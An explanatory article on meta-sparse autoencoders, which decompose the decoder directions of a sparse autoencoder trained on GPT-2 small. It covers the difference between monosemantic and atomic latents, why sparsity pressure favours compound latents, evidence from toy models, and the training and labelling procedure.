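# Meta-sparse autoencoders and the decomposition of dictionary latents

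## What is a dictionary latent, and what would make one atomic?

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks work, often use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that breaks a language model's internal activity into a long list of directions. Most of these directions respond to something a person can name, such as references to Einstein or to rugby. A meta-sparse autoencoder, or meta-SAE, is a second, smaller SAE trained on these directions. It approximates each one as a sum of a few simpler directions. For example, it breaks the Einstein direction into science, famous people, astronomy, German names, electricity and words that begin with a capital E.

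*Showing SAE Latents Are Not Atomic Using Meta-SAEs* (Bussmann, Pearce and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method in August 2024 on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research. Six weeks earlier, *Stitching SAEs of different sizes* (Bussmann and Leask) had described a way to move pieces from one SAE into another to see what the larger one adds. Both projects came out of MATS, a mentoring programme for alignment researchers. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the machine-learning conference ICLR, combined the two lines of work. It applied stitching to two language models, OpenAI's GPT-2 small and Google's Gemma 2 2B, but reported meta-SAE results only for GPT-2 small, which dates from 2019.

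Researchers disagree about whether the directions an SAE finds are basic units of the model's computation or convenient combinations of simpler units.

### How an SAE rebuilds an activation

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it holds an activation vector for each token, which is a list of 768 numbers in GPT-2 small. The GPT-2 SAEs discussed here take this vector from the residual stream, the main channel that carries information from layer to layer.

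Reading a network's activity one neuron at a time mostly fails. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe a neuron in a small language model that responds to a mix of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. They suspect superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction, a particular combination of many neurons. This can work as long as only a few features are present at once.

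An SAE tries to undo this packing. Let $x$ be an activation vector with $n$ entries, and let $m$ be the number of directions available to the SAE. That number is the dictionary size, and it usually exceeds $n$ by a wide margin. The encoder turns the activation vector into $m$ activation values:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc})$$

Here $W_{enc}$ is a matrix with $m$ rows and $n$ columns, $b_{enc}$ is a vector of offsets, and $\sigma$ is a function that sets negative values to zero and, in some designs, small positive ones too. Nearly all entries of $f(x)$ end up at zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation vector from the few that remain:

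$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec} = b_{dec} + \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(x)\,d_i$$

The vector $d_i$ is the $i$-th column of $W_{dec}$. The reconstruction is the sum of a fixed vector $b_{dec}$ and a few of these directions, each scaled by its activation value. Suppose a toy SAE has directions $d_1 = (1, 0)$ and $d_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$, with $b_{dec} = 0$, and their activation values on some input are 2 and 5. The reconstruction is $(2, 0) + (3, 4) = (5, 4)$. If the true activation vector was $(5, 5)$, the squared error is 1.

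Each index $i$ in the sum corresponds to one latent, which has an encoder row and a decoder direction $d_i$. The encoder row determines when the latent is active and how strongly, and the decoder direction is what the latent adds to the reconstruction when active. A meta-SAE decomposes the decoder directions.

Training adjusts both matrices over a large body of text to lower the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda\,S(f(x)) + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{aux}$$

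Training minimizes the squared reconstruction error to keep reconstructions accurate and the sparsity penalty $S$ to keep the number of active latents small. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between the two. Some designs add an auxiliary term, $\mathcal{L}_{aux}$, to revive latents that have stopped activating.

Researchers would like to penalise L0, the number of latents active on an input, which papers usually report as an average over many inputs. A count gives training no gradient, so early SAEs penalised the sum of the activation values instead (the L1 norm). An SAE can lower this penalty without activating fewer latents, by shrinking all its activation values and lengthening its decoder directions to compensate. Bricken and colleagues prevented this by fixing every decoder direction at length one. The GPT-2 SAE that Leask and colleagues decompose has 49,152 latents and an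 average L0 of 42.4, so fewer than one latent in a thousand is active on a typical token.

A feature is a property of the input that the model represents. A latent is an element of a particular SAE, and it may or may not correspond to a feature. Earlier papers used "feature" for both. *Gemma Scope* (2024), which documents a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, separates the two terms, and the meta-SAE work follows it. The distinction matters here because the argument is about whether latents match features one to one, and using the same word for both assumes that they do.

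### Measuring closeness and accuracy

Cosine similarity measures how nearly two vectors point the same way. It is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. For the toy directions above, the dot product is $1 \times 0.6 + 0 \times 0.8 = 0.6$ and both lengths are 1, so the cosine similarity is 0.6. Doubling the length of either vector would not change the similarity. A value of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at a right angle.

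In 768 dimensions, two directions picked at random usually have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero. A cosine of 0.3 is therefore well outside what chance would give, even though it would look like a weak resemblance in two dimensions.

Variance explained measures how much smaller the squared error of a set of reconstructions is than the squared error from predicting the average every time. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) use the same baseline to normalise their errors in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. Suppose the values are 2, 4 and 6. Their average is 4, and predicting 4 each time gives squared errors of 4, 0 and 4, a total of 8. If an SAE reconstructs the values as 3, 4 and 5, its squared errors are 1, 0 and 1, a total of 2. This is a quarter of the baseline error, so the SAE explains 75% of the variance. For vectors, squared distances replace squared differences.

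### TopK, BatchTopK and the threshold

Besides allowing the loophole, the L1 penalty shrinks all activation values toward zero, including those that should be large, because it depends on their size as well as their number. Gao and colleagues avoid this by dropping the penalty and changing the activation function. Their TopK SAE computes a value for every latent, keeps the $k$ largest and sets the rest to zero. This fixes L0 at $k$, with no penalty coefficient to tune.

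The drawback is that every input gets exactly $k$ latents, however much information it carries. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, apply the limit to a whole batch of inputs instead. For a batch of $n$ inputs (a different $n$ from the length of the activation vector), BatchTopK keeps the $n \times k$ largest values, so the number of latents can vary between inputs.

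For example, with two inputs and $k = 2$, the latents might have values 9, 8, 7 and 1 on the first input and 5, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 on the second. TopK keeps 9 and 8 from the first and 5 and 0.5 from the second. BatchTopK keeps the four largest values overall, which are 9, 8, 7 and 5. The first input then has three active latents and the second has one, so the average is still two.

Under the batch rule, whether a latent is active on one input depends on the other inputs in the batch, which is undesirable in a finished tool. So after training, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda replace the rule with a fixed threshold $\theta$. They find the smallest value the batch rule kept in each of several batches (5 in the example) and average those minima. A latent is then active if its value exceeds $\theta$, whatever else is in the batch. The average L0 on an unusual set of inputs can be somewhat above or below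 $k$, because $k$ constrains only the training.

On GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B, at an average of 32 active latents, BatchTopK reconstructed activations more accurately than TopK. The number of active latents varied by input, from one to more than 80. The inputs with very few were mostly the marker at the start of a text, where there is little to encode. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda did not measure whether people find BatchTopK latents easier to interpret, but they expect them to be about as interpretable as TopK latents because the designs are so similar. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses BatchTopK, including its threshold, for all its SAEs.

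BatchTopK is also relevant here because Leask and colleagues say in their conference abstract that they introduced it to train meta-SAEs. It lets the number of active latents vary between inputs. This is useful because, if latents are compounds, there is no reason to expect them all to have the same number of parts.

### Monosemantic does not mean atomic

A latent is monosemantic if it responds to one coherent concept. The neuron that mixes Korean text with HTTP requests is not monosemantic. SAE latents typically do much better, which is the main reason people use them. A latent is atomic if it does not divide into simpler meaningful components. A monosemantic latent is not necessarily atomic, because its one concept may still divide into simpler ones.

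Bussmann, Pearce and colleagues illustrate the difference between monosemantic and atomic latents with coloured shapes. In their example, a model represents three shapes (circle, triangle, square) and four colours (white, red, green, black), each with its own direction. A latent that fires only on red triangles is monosemantic and easy to label from its examples, but it isn't atomic because it combines a colour and a shape. If the directions for red and triangle are at right angles, the natural decoder direction for "red triangle" is halfway between them, with a cosine similarity of about 0.71 to each.

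The two properties also call for different evidence. To judge whether a latent is monosemantic, researchers look at the text that activates it. A meta-SAE takes only decoder directions as input, so it can show at most that one direction is close to a sum of others. The equations don't require latents with similar directions to have similar activations, although in practice the two seem closely related. Leask and colleagues compared GPT-2 SAEs with 768 and 1,536 latents and found that, where two decoder directions had a cosine similarity above 0.5, similarity of direction tracked similarity of activation well (a coefficient of determination of 0.87, where 1 is a perfect fit).

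Some of the confusion comes from old jargon. SAEs descend from sparse dictionary learning, a branch of signal processing in which the standard word for a dictionary element is "atom". The word suggests that the element is indivisible, whether or not anyone has tested for it. *Position* (2025), which argues for using SAEs to discover unknown concepts, still describes SAE latents as often capturing "atomic concepts". The question was still current in October 2026, as shown by the title of *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) and the phrase "atomic interpretable unit" in the subtitle of *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026).

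### The hope for canonical units

The idea that SAEs might reach the basic units comes from Bricken and colleagues, who trained dictionaries of increasing size on the same small model and saw broad latents split into families of narrower ones. A single latent for base64, a scheme for writing data as text, became three in a larger dictionary and many more in an even larger one. They conjectured that there is an idealised set of "true features" that dictionary learning would return if the dictionary's size were unlimited. A small dictionary would then summarise that set coarsely, and choosing exactly the right size would matter less than it seems. They took no position on whether models are really composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact.

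Leask and colleagues make the hope testable by defining a set of units as canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic. The coloured shapes show that a dictionary can meet some of these conditions without meeting the others. A dictionary with one latent for each of the twelve colour-and-shape combinations is complete, and each latent is monosemantic, but it isn't atomic. A dictionary with latents for the three shapes and for every colour except green could be atomic but would be incomplete. If one training run returned the seven latents for single colours and shapes, and another with an equally good loss returned the twelve combinations, the result would not be unique.

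The evidence on uniqueness is mixed. Bricken and colleagues found some support for it when they trained two copies of their model from different random starting points and compared the dictionaries. The median latent in one had an activation correlation of 0.72 with its best match in the other, compared with 0.46 for the models' neurons. EleutherAI, an open research group, found less agreement. SAEs that differed only in their random seed shared about 53% of their latents, and the overlap shrank as the SAEs grew. Many of the unshared latents were interpretable, so one can't dismiss them as noise. Leask and colleagues report a much higher figure for GPT-2 SAEs of equal size, with 94% of latents having a counterpart at a cosine similarity above 0.7. But their rule lets several latents share a counterpart, which can only raise the figure compared with one-to-one matching.

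Reconstruction alone also cannot separate two features that always occur together in the data, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, points out. More training does not remove this limit, so separating the features requires a further assumption.

A larger dictionary does not guarantee finding the true features either. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide SAE with only one latent active at a time could reconstruct every activation perfectly by having a latent for every point in the space. That SAE would be as sparse and accurate as possible, but it would explain nothing. Identifying the true features in Bricken and colleagues' conjecture therefore takes more than a low loss and a large dictionary.

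Leask and colleagues built a test for each of the other two conditions, stitching for completeness and meta-SAEs for atomicity. They say they are uncertain whether canonical units exist.

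## Why would sparse training merge simpler features into one latent?

An SAE's loss depends on reconstruction accuracy and sparsity, not on whether each latent is atomic. If one compound latent reconstructs an input as well as two simple ones, using the compound latent gives a lower loss. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with a version of the coloured-shape example that has three colours (red, green, blue) and three shapes (circle, square, triangle).

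### Six simple latents or nine compound ones

Suppose the model has a direction for each of three colours and three shapes, and all six directions have length one and are at right angles to each other. Every input has one colour and one shape, and all nine combinations are equally common. The activation vector for a blue square is $c_{blue} + s_{square}$. For simplicity, let $b_{dec} = 0$.

An SAE with six simple latents can use the model's six directions as its decoder directions. A blue square activates two latents, each with a value of 1, and the reconstruction is exact. L0 and the L1 norm are both 2.

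An SAE with nine latents can have one for each combination. The decoder direction for "blue square" is

$$d = \frac{c_{blue} + s_{square}}{\sqrt{2}}$$

where dividing by $\sqrt{2}$ keeps the length at one. A blue square activates only this latent, with a value of $\sqrt{2}$, and the reconstruction is again exact. L0 is 1 and the L1 norm is about 1.41.

The encoder must keep this latent inactive on a blue circle, which shares the colour and has a dot product of 0.71 with $d$. An encoder row of $2d$ with an offset of $-\sqrt{2}$ does this. It gives 1.41 for a blue square, exactly zero for a blue circle or a red square, and a negative value for a red circle, which the activation function sets to zero. An ordinary SAE encoder can therefore implement the compound dictionary.

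When both dictionaries reconstruct the input exactly, the L1 penalty is the whole loss, which is $2\lambda$ for the simple dictionary and about $1.41\lambda$ for the compound one. In practice, training would lower the loss further by shrinking the activations, which introduces a small reconstruction error, but the compound dictionary would still have the lower loss. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the best achievable loss is 0.195 for the simple directions and 0.139 for the compound ones.

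TopK with $k = 1$ gives the same result for a different reason. The simple dictionary can activate only one latent, so it must omit either the colour or the shape. This leaves a squared error of 1, which the best choice of $b_{dec}$ lowers to 2/3. The compound dictionary still has no error. Both rules favour it even though colour and shape are independent, so the merged latents would reflect the sparsity rule rather than any link between blue and square in the data.

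With $k = 2$, both dictionaries reconstruct every input exactly, so their TopK losses are equal. Compounds therefore have an advantage under TopK only when $k$ is smaller than the number of features present.

The compound dictionary also has a different geometry. Two compounds that share a colour, such as blue square and blue circle, have a cosine similarity of

$$\frac{(c_{blue} + s_{square}) \cdot (c_{blue} + s_{circle})}{2} = \frac{1}{2}$$

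The same holds for two compounds that share a shape, while those that share neither are at a right angle. Of the 36 pairs among the nine compounds, 18 have a cosine of 0.5 and the other 18 have a cosine of 0. In the simple dictionary, every pair has a cosine of 0. Shared components therefore leave a regular pattern in the decoder directions, which a meta-SAE is trained to find.

### What compounds cost

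Compound latents take up more of the dictionary. With ten colours and ten shapes, a dictionary needs 20 simple latents or 100 compound ones. With a third property that also has ten values, it needs 30 or 1,000. This is why Leask and colleagues draw the simple dictionary as the smaller SAE and the compound one as the larger. Larger SAEs have more room to trade extra latents for greater sparsity.

The calculation also assumed that blue and square always appear at equal strength. If their strengths $a$ and $b$ vary, the blue-square direction leaves a squared error of $(a-b)^2/2$. When both vary independently and evenly between 0 and 1, the average error is one eighth of the input's average squared length. A compound latent therefore works best when its parts appear in a roughly fixed ratio.

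Till (2024), in *Do sparse autoencoders find “true features”?*, illustrates this with a model that has two common features and one rare one. An SAE with three latents could learn one feature per latent. But if the common features often appear together, it could instead use two latents for each common feature alone and the third for the pair, leaving none for the rare feature. The reconstruction error this adds on the few inputs with the rare feature may be smaller than the reduction in sparsity penalty on the many inputs with both common ones. A fourth latent doesn't necessarily capture the rare feature, because the SAE may use it for the same pair in a different ratio.

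Till suspects that this happens in real SAEs. Bricken and colleagues found hundreds of latents for the word "the" in particular contexts, such as mathematical prose or physics writing. They took this as a sign that the model's true features are even more fine-grained. On Till's reading, the true features are "the", "mathematical prose" and "physics writing", and the SAE has learned their common combinations.

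A commenter on Till's post measured a public SAE for GPT-2 small and found that its latents have much closer nearest neighbours than random directions do. The difference persists for the 100th-nearest neighbour. Latents that share components would produce this pattern, but so would a model that places related features near each other.

### When one feature implies another

Blue doesn't imply square. Many specific concepts do imply more general ones, and this gives a second route to compound latents.

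Suppose a model represents "German" and "physicist" with the directions $g$ and $p$, and whatever is specific to Einstein with a direction $e$. These are orthogonal unit vectors. If every mention of Einstein also activates the two general features, the activation vector is $e + g + p$. Three separate latents would reconstruct this vector with an L0 of 3 and an L1 norm of 3. A single latent with the direction $(e + g + p)/\sqrt{3}$ would also reconstruct it, with an L0 of 1 and an L1 norm of about 1.73.

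In this case, the compound needs no extra latent. The SAE still has three latents (German, physicist and Einstein), but the Einstein decoder direction now includes the other two. A latent for $e$ alone is also unnecessary, because $e$ never occurs without the other two features. Entailment should therefore produce compounds even in a dictionary with exactly as many latents as there are features.

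The saving depends on the German and physicist latents staying inactive when Einstein appears, because otherwise the reconstruction would include those components twice. The German latent can do this if its encoder row is $g - e$, which outputs 1 for other Germans and 0 for Einstein. Someone using this latent to find mentions of Germans would miss the mentions of Einstein.

### Splitting, composition and absorption

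Researchers have named three ways in which a latent can become more specific than the feature behind it. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima et al., 2025) attributes all three to the pressure for sparsity.

In feature splitting, several narrower latents replace a broad one as the dictionary grows. For example, three latents replaced the one for base64, and they respond to letters, digits and encoded ASCII (ordinary text written in base64). Bussmann and colleagues point out that each narrower latent still contains the general direction, so a latent for commas includes the direction for punctuation marks.

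In feature composition, a latent merges features that don't imply each other, as the blue-square latent does.

In feature absorption, the general latent remains but stops firing on some of the inputs it should cover. Bussmann and colleagues found an example in a small model trained on children's stories. In an SAE with 300 latents, one latent fired on "she", "her", "girl" and female names such as "Lily" and "Sue". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the matching latent didn't fire on "Lily", because a separate latent for that name fired instead. Someone who saw only the larger SAE might conclude that the model doesn't treat Lily as a female name.

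These categories overlap in practice. For example, a latent for digits in base64 is the product of a split if the model has no general feature for digits, and a composition of "base64" and "digit" if it does. All three processes can also produce a component that several decoder directions share. A meta-SAE can detect that component, but the directions alone are not enough to determine which process produced it.

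### What the toy models show

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so researchers have tested these arguments on artificial data whose features they chose. *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* (Anders, Neo and colleagues, 2024) describes the first such experiment on composed features.

Anders and colleagues trained a tiny network to compress four input features into two hidden values and then recover them. The features formed two sets, $\{x_1, x_2\}$ and $\{y_1, y_2\}$. Each input contained one feature from each set, with all four combinations equally likely and strengths between 0 and 1. The network stored the two members of a set as opposite directions, so the $x$ features lay along one axis of a plane and the $y$ features along the other. They then trained SAEs with an L1 penalty on the hidden values. An SAE latent that points along an axis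 represents a true feature, while one that points along a diagonal represents a combination of an $x$ and a $y$ feature.

Anders and colleagues first gave the two features in each input the same strength. Of five SAEs with identical settings, only one found even a single true feature, and changing the learning rate or the penalty coefficient didn't fix this. When the strengths varied independently, the SAEs found the diagonals even more cleanly. This surprised the researchers because these combinations of features are less prominent in such data. Finally, they gave 75% of the inputs only one feature. More SAEs then found true features, but many still did not.

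Commenters under the post questioned whether this was a failure. The SAE is trained only on points in a plane, with no information about which axes the experimenters intended. In the equal-strength version, every point lies on a diagonal, so the diagonals are arguably the real features of the data. Anders accepted this criticism of the first dataset and wrote that he no longer thought the design was the best way to study the question.

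A calculation helps to separate the three versions. If an input has strengths $a$ and $b$, an exact reconstruction has an L1 norm of $a + b$ along the axes and $\sqrt{2}\max(a, b)$ along the diagonals. The averages, for a dictionary of four latents, are:

| Version | True features (axes) | Combinations (diagonals) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal strengths | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Independent strengths | 1.00 | 0.94 |
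| 75% of inputs with one feature | 0.63 | 0.77 |

The penalty is lower for combinations in the first two versions, as the sparsity argument predicts, though only slightly in the second. In the third it is lower for the true features, so SAEs that still settled on the diagonals probably hadn't reached the minimum of their loss, at least where the penalty was mild. Till suspected something similar in the first version, where few runs came close to the exact diagonals. The experiment therefore supports the claim that sparsity can favour compounds, but some of its results may come from poor optimisation in a very small network.

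It's also unclear how far the result extends to larger sets of features. Two sets of two features have four members and four combinations, but two sets of $N$ have $2N$ members and $N^2$ combinations, so each combination becomes rare as $N$ grows. Anders and colleagues expected SAEs to recover the true features then. One commenter recalled a toy experiment by Lee Sharkey and others, with many more features, in which some settings reconstructed the original data perfectly. Neither the expectation nor the experiment establishes what happens to a few features that nearly always occur together.

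Bussmann and colleagues tested the entailment route on artificial features arranged in a tree, where a child feature can appear only if its parent does. They gave a standard SAE 20 latents, enough to represent each feature separately, but it didn't recover the true features. The parent latents stopped firing whenever one of their children was active, and the directions of parents and children became similar, which is consistent with the Einstein calculation. This is stronger evidence than the experiment with two sets of features, because another dictionary of the same size, trained on the same data with a modified method, came close to recovering the true directions.

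*Sparse but Wrong* (2025) varies the L0 of BatchTopK SAEs and finds that when it is too low, the SAE mixes correlated features to improve reconstruction. This matches the coloured-shape example, where compounds win at $k = 1$ and lose their advantage at $k = 2$. An L0 that is too high also produces mixed features. According to *Sparse but Wrong*, most SAEs in common use have an L0 that is too low. If so, compound latents should be widespread. The evidence is less direct for language models than for toy models, because it rests on the L0 at which simple classifiers built on a few latents work best. *Feature Hedging* (2025) connects correlated features with a different problem, SAEs that are too narrow, so small dictionaries may also produce compounds.

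Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) report in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* that SAEs recovered only 9% of the true features in a synthetic test. That figure alone doesn't distinguish features that had merged with others from features the SAEs had missed altogether.

### Compounds in the model itself

All of this assumes that the model stores simple features and the SAE merges them, but the model might also build compounds itself. Leask and colleagues credit *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024), among others, with the prediction that the sparsity penalty favours composed features, though that paper's argument is mainly about how networks might represent relationships.

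Adding directions can't express every relationship. A duck on a capybara and a capybara on a duck would both be "duck" plus "capybara". A network could tell them apart by binding features, which means giving each ordered pair its own representation. One scheme multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of the other and compresses the resulting table to the original vector's size. With $m$ simple features, this could create up to $m^2$ compound ones. Wattenberg and Viégas see a possible sign of binding in the dictionary that Bricken and colleagues published. It has a latent for prepositions in scientific contexts and another for prepositions in discussions of poetry, but none for prepositions in general.

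If binding explains these latents, a better training loss for the SAE would not remove them, because the compounds are in the activations. Rare compounds would also be hard to find. For example, "inspiring" and "architecture" might each be common enough for an SAE to learn, while "inspiring architecture" is not. Wattenberg and Viégas present all this as conjecture and note that earlier searches for this kind of binding in real networks had mixed results.

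They also saw a reason for optimism, since a principled way of "factoring" compound features could help to identify the primitive ones. A meta-SAE attempts something like this, but only for compounds that are sums, such as blue square and blue circle, which have a cosine of 0.5. Under the multiplication scheme, two compounds that share a part would be almost at a right angle if the compression roughly preserves angles, so a method that looks for shared directions would find nothing in common between them.

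## How is a second dictionary trained on the decoder directions of the first?

A meta-SAE is an ordinary SAE trained on unusual data: the decoder directions of the base SAE, which is the one to be decomposed.

### The procedure

1. Take a trained base SAE and freeze it, so that nothing in the later steps changes its weights.
2. Copy out its decoder directions. Each one becomes a training example, so a base SAE with 49,152 latents gives 49,152 examples.
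3. Train a much smaller SAE to rebuild these vectors as sums of a few directions from its own dictionary. The elements of this dictionary are the meta-latents.
4. For each base latent, read off which meta-latents are active on its decoder direction, and how strongly.

The equations are almost the same as before. Let $d_i$ be the decoder direction of base latent $i$, and let $u_1, \dots, u_p$ be the directions of the $p$ meta-latents. The meta-SAE computes

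$$a(d_i) = \text{BatchTopK}(W'_{enc}\,d_i + b'_{enc})$$

$$\hat{d}_i = b'_{dec} + \sum_{j=1}^{p} a_j(d_i)\,u_j$$

and training lowers the average error over a batch $B$ of base latents:

$$\mathcal{L}_{meta} = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{i \in B} \lVert d_i - \hat{d}_i \rVert^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{aux}$$

The loss has no sparsity penalty, because BatchTopK sets the average number of active meta-latents directly. With 4,096 directions in a batch, 2,304 meta-latents and $k = 4$, BatchTopK keeps 16,384 of 9.4 million values.

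The auxiliary term applies to dead latents, which the forum post *BatchTopK a simple improvement for TopK SAEs* defines as those that have not activated for five batches. For each input, it uses the 512 dead latents with the largest values to reconstruct the error left by the active latents. The loss from this reconstruction has a weight of 1/32 in the total loss. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the batch rule, as in other BatchTopK SAEs. In the post's tests on ordinary SAEs, the threshold also improved reconstruction slightly.

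The meta-SAE is trained only on the base SAE's decoder directions, not on text or model activations. A reader of *Showing SAE Latents Are Not Atomic Using Meta-SAEs* asked whether one could train a meta-SAE on text from a single domain, such as code, to get finer components there. The reply was that the dataset is "literally the decoder directions" and involves no tokens. Text affects the meta-SAE only through the base SAE, which learned its directions from text. The training data therefore contain no information about how often a base latent fires or which others fire with it, except for any trace this has left in the angles between directions.

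Researchers can test an ordinary SAE on text it has never processed, but a meta-SAE has no new data to test on, because the 49,152 directions are both its training set and the complete list of things to decompose. Training a meta-SAE is therefore more like compressing a fixed table than learning a rule for new cases.

### The GPT-2 meta-SAE

The first meta-SAE decomposes a base SAE for the residual stream of GPT-2 small at layer 8. Leask and colleagues trained the base SAE, which has 49,152 latents, on 300 million tokens of OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, with an L1 coefficient of 0.00008. The meta-SAE has 2,304 meta-latents, about one for every 21 base latents, and an average of four are active on each base latent. BatchTopK allows this number to vary. For example, the latent for the Android operating system has three active meta-latents, the one for rugby has five and the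 one for Einstein has six.

The two accounts of the training differ in batch size and length. The original post gives 2,000 batches of 16,384 directions, which is 32.8 million examples, or about 667 passes through the data. Leask and colleagues give 2,000 full passes with a batch size of 4,096, using the Adam optimiser with a learning rate of 0.0001. That is 98.3 million examples and 24,000 weight updates, compared with 2,000 updates in the post. The number 2,000 appears in both accounts with different units, so one of them could be a mistake. Leask and colleagues may instead have retrained the meta-SAE for the paper, but their sample decompositions match the post's, including a component for Californian cities in the Android latent. Anyone repeating the experiment would have to try both schedules or start from the weights released with the post.

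The trained meta-SAE explained 55.47% of the variance in the decoder directions. The researchers chose the settings after "some limited experimentation", looking at both reconstruction and interpretability. This is reasonable for a first attempt, but the interpretability of the meta-latents is not entirely independent evidence, because the researchers used it in choosing which meta-SAE to report.

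### Recovering the coloured shapes, or copying them

We can work through the method by hand with the coloured shapes. Suppose the base SAE has nine compound latents, one for each pairing of three colours and three shapes. The training set is then their decoder directions, such as $d = (c_{blue} + s_{square})/\sqrt{2}$ for blue square.

Give the meta-SAE six meta-latents, set $k = 2$, and leave all offsets and the fixed vector at zero. One solution uses the model's six simple directions as both the encoder rows and the meta-latent directions. The blue-square vector has a dot product of $1/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.707$ with $c_{blue}$, the same with $s_{square}$, and zero with the other four. A batch of all nine vectors produces 54 values, of which 18 are 0.707 and the rest are zero. BatchTopK keeps the 18 largest, and the reconstruction is

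$$0.707\,c_{blue} + 0.707\,s_{square} = d$$

The error is zero for all nine vectors. Blue square decomposes into blue and square, each at 0.707, although neither simple direction was in the training set. The meta-SAE can recover them because each colour and each shape occurs in three of the nine compounds.

Even here, zero error doesn't guarantee that the meta-latents match the model's directions. Adding any fixed vector to the three colour directions and subtracting it from the three shape directions leaves every sum unchanged. One such shift keeps all six directions at length one but reduces the cosine similarity between the meta-latent for blue and the model's direction for blue to 0.67. That meta-latent would still be active on exactly the three blue compounds, so a person would label it correctly.

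With nine meta-latents and $k = 1$, the meta-SAE can copy the nine compounds into its own dictionary. If the encoder rows are the compounds themselves, each vector gives a value of 1 on its own copy, 0.5 on the four that share its colour or shape, and 0 on the other four. The nine largest of the 81 values are the 1s, so the reconstruction is again exact, but each compound, such as blue square, decomposes only into itself, with an activation of 1.

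This solution has half as many active meta-latents as the first, but it is useless. Raising $k$ to 2 doesn't rule it out, because with suitable offsets the copies still give zero error. The loss is therefore the same whether the meta-SAE separates the compounds or memorises them.

### Why the size has to be small, and what it decides

At full scale, too, a meta-SAE with 49,152 meta-latents could copy the whole base dictionary, and the original post predicts that one as large as the base dictionary would learn the same latents. A much smaller dictionary prevents this. Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, argues that a dictionary this small cannot memorise individual decoder directions and has to find directions that many base latents share. For the GPT-2 meta-SAE, the base directions contain 37.7 million numbers and the meta-latent directions contain 1.8 million. Including the roughly 200,000 activation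 values that link the two, the description is about one-twentieth the size of the original.

Levinson's argument rules out copying the whole dictionary, but a meta-SAE could still copy some latents. A reply under the original post suggests that a meta-latent for a base latent that doesn't split could still be worthwhile, because it entirely explains a latent that is otherwise hard to explain. A meta-latent could also represent the average of a group of near-duplicates, such as many latents for the word "the" in different contexts. Many base latents would then share it, but it would not necessarily be simpler than they are.

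The size of the meta-dictionary therefore affects the decomposition as well as the accuracy. In the toy case, the same base latent was split into blue and square with six meta-latents but could be a single unit with nine. Even a small meta-dictionary can favour copies over parts if the sparsity limit is too tight. With six meta-latents and $k = 1$, the simple directions can supply only the colour or the shape of each compound, which leaves an average squared error of 1/2. Copying six compounds and ignoring the other three reduces the error to 1/3.

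Published meta-SAEs differ considerably in both settings. In their work on Matryoshka SAEs, Bussmann and colleagues made each meta-SAE a quarter of the size of its base SAE. Levinson trained the base SAE and meta-SAE together on GPT-2 large, using 20,480 base latents and 1,800 meta-latents. The last column below gives the average number of activations per meta-latent, assuming that none are dead.

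| Meta-SAE | Size relative to base | Average active per base latent | Average base latents per meta-latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leask and colleagues | 4.7% | 4 | 85 |
| Levinson | 8.8% | 8 | 91 |
| Bussmann and colleagues (Matryoshka work) | 25% | 4 | 16 |

A meta-latent shared by 16 base latents can be much more specific than one shared by 85. Variance explained is comparable only between meta-SAEs with the same settings, because a larger dictionary or a higher $k$ makes reconstruction easier. Levinson took the relative size roughly from the earlier work without testing alternatives, and lists its effect as a question for future research.

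### Sign and weight

Like a standard SAE, a meta-SAE cannot have negative activation values, so it can add a direction but cannot subtract it. If a model stores two features as opposite directions along one axis, as the tiny network of Anders and colleagues did, the meta-SAE needs a separate meta-latent for each. A base direction best described as "A without B" has no short description unless some meta-latent points away from B. The restriction makes a decomposition easier to read as a list of parts, but it relies on the assumption that latents are built by addition.

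The other choice is to weight every base latent equally. A latent that fires on one token in a hundred and one that fires on one in a million each supply a single training example, and this affects which meta-latents are worth learning. A commenter on the original post proposed instead sampling the directions in proportion to their average activation on text.

The researchers also trained a meta-SAE on the pooled decoder directions of eight GPT-2 SAEs with between 768 and 98,304 latents, a total of 195,840 examples. A concept that several of the SAEs represent appears several times in the pool, so it has more influence on training. Latents from the smaller SAEs needed fewer meta-latents on average, and the researchers suspected this was because training favors giving a recurring direction its own meta-latent.

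### How a meta-latent gets its label

A meta-latent activates on decoder directions rather than on text, so its label has to come from the base latents.

Leask and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model, to label the meta-latents in two stages. For each base latent, they gave the model text sequences that activated the latent to varying degrees and asked for an explanation that fitted them. Then, for each meta-latent, they gave the model the explanations of all the base latents on which the meta-latent was active, along with some of those base latents' top activating examples, and asked what the base latents had in common. The answer became the meta-latent's label. People then shortened the labels for the examples in the paper.

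Text is used again only after the meta-SAE has finished training. This is useful because the labels cannot have influenced how any latent was decomposed. But each meta-latent's label is based on descriptions of base latents, so a wrong description can carry over to it. A model asked for a common theme among dozens of descriptions will also tend to supply one even if the latents are only loosely related.

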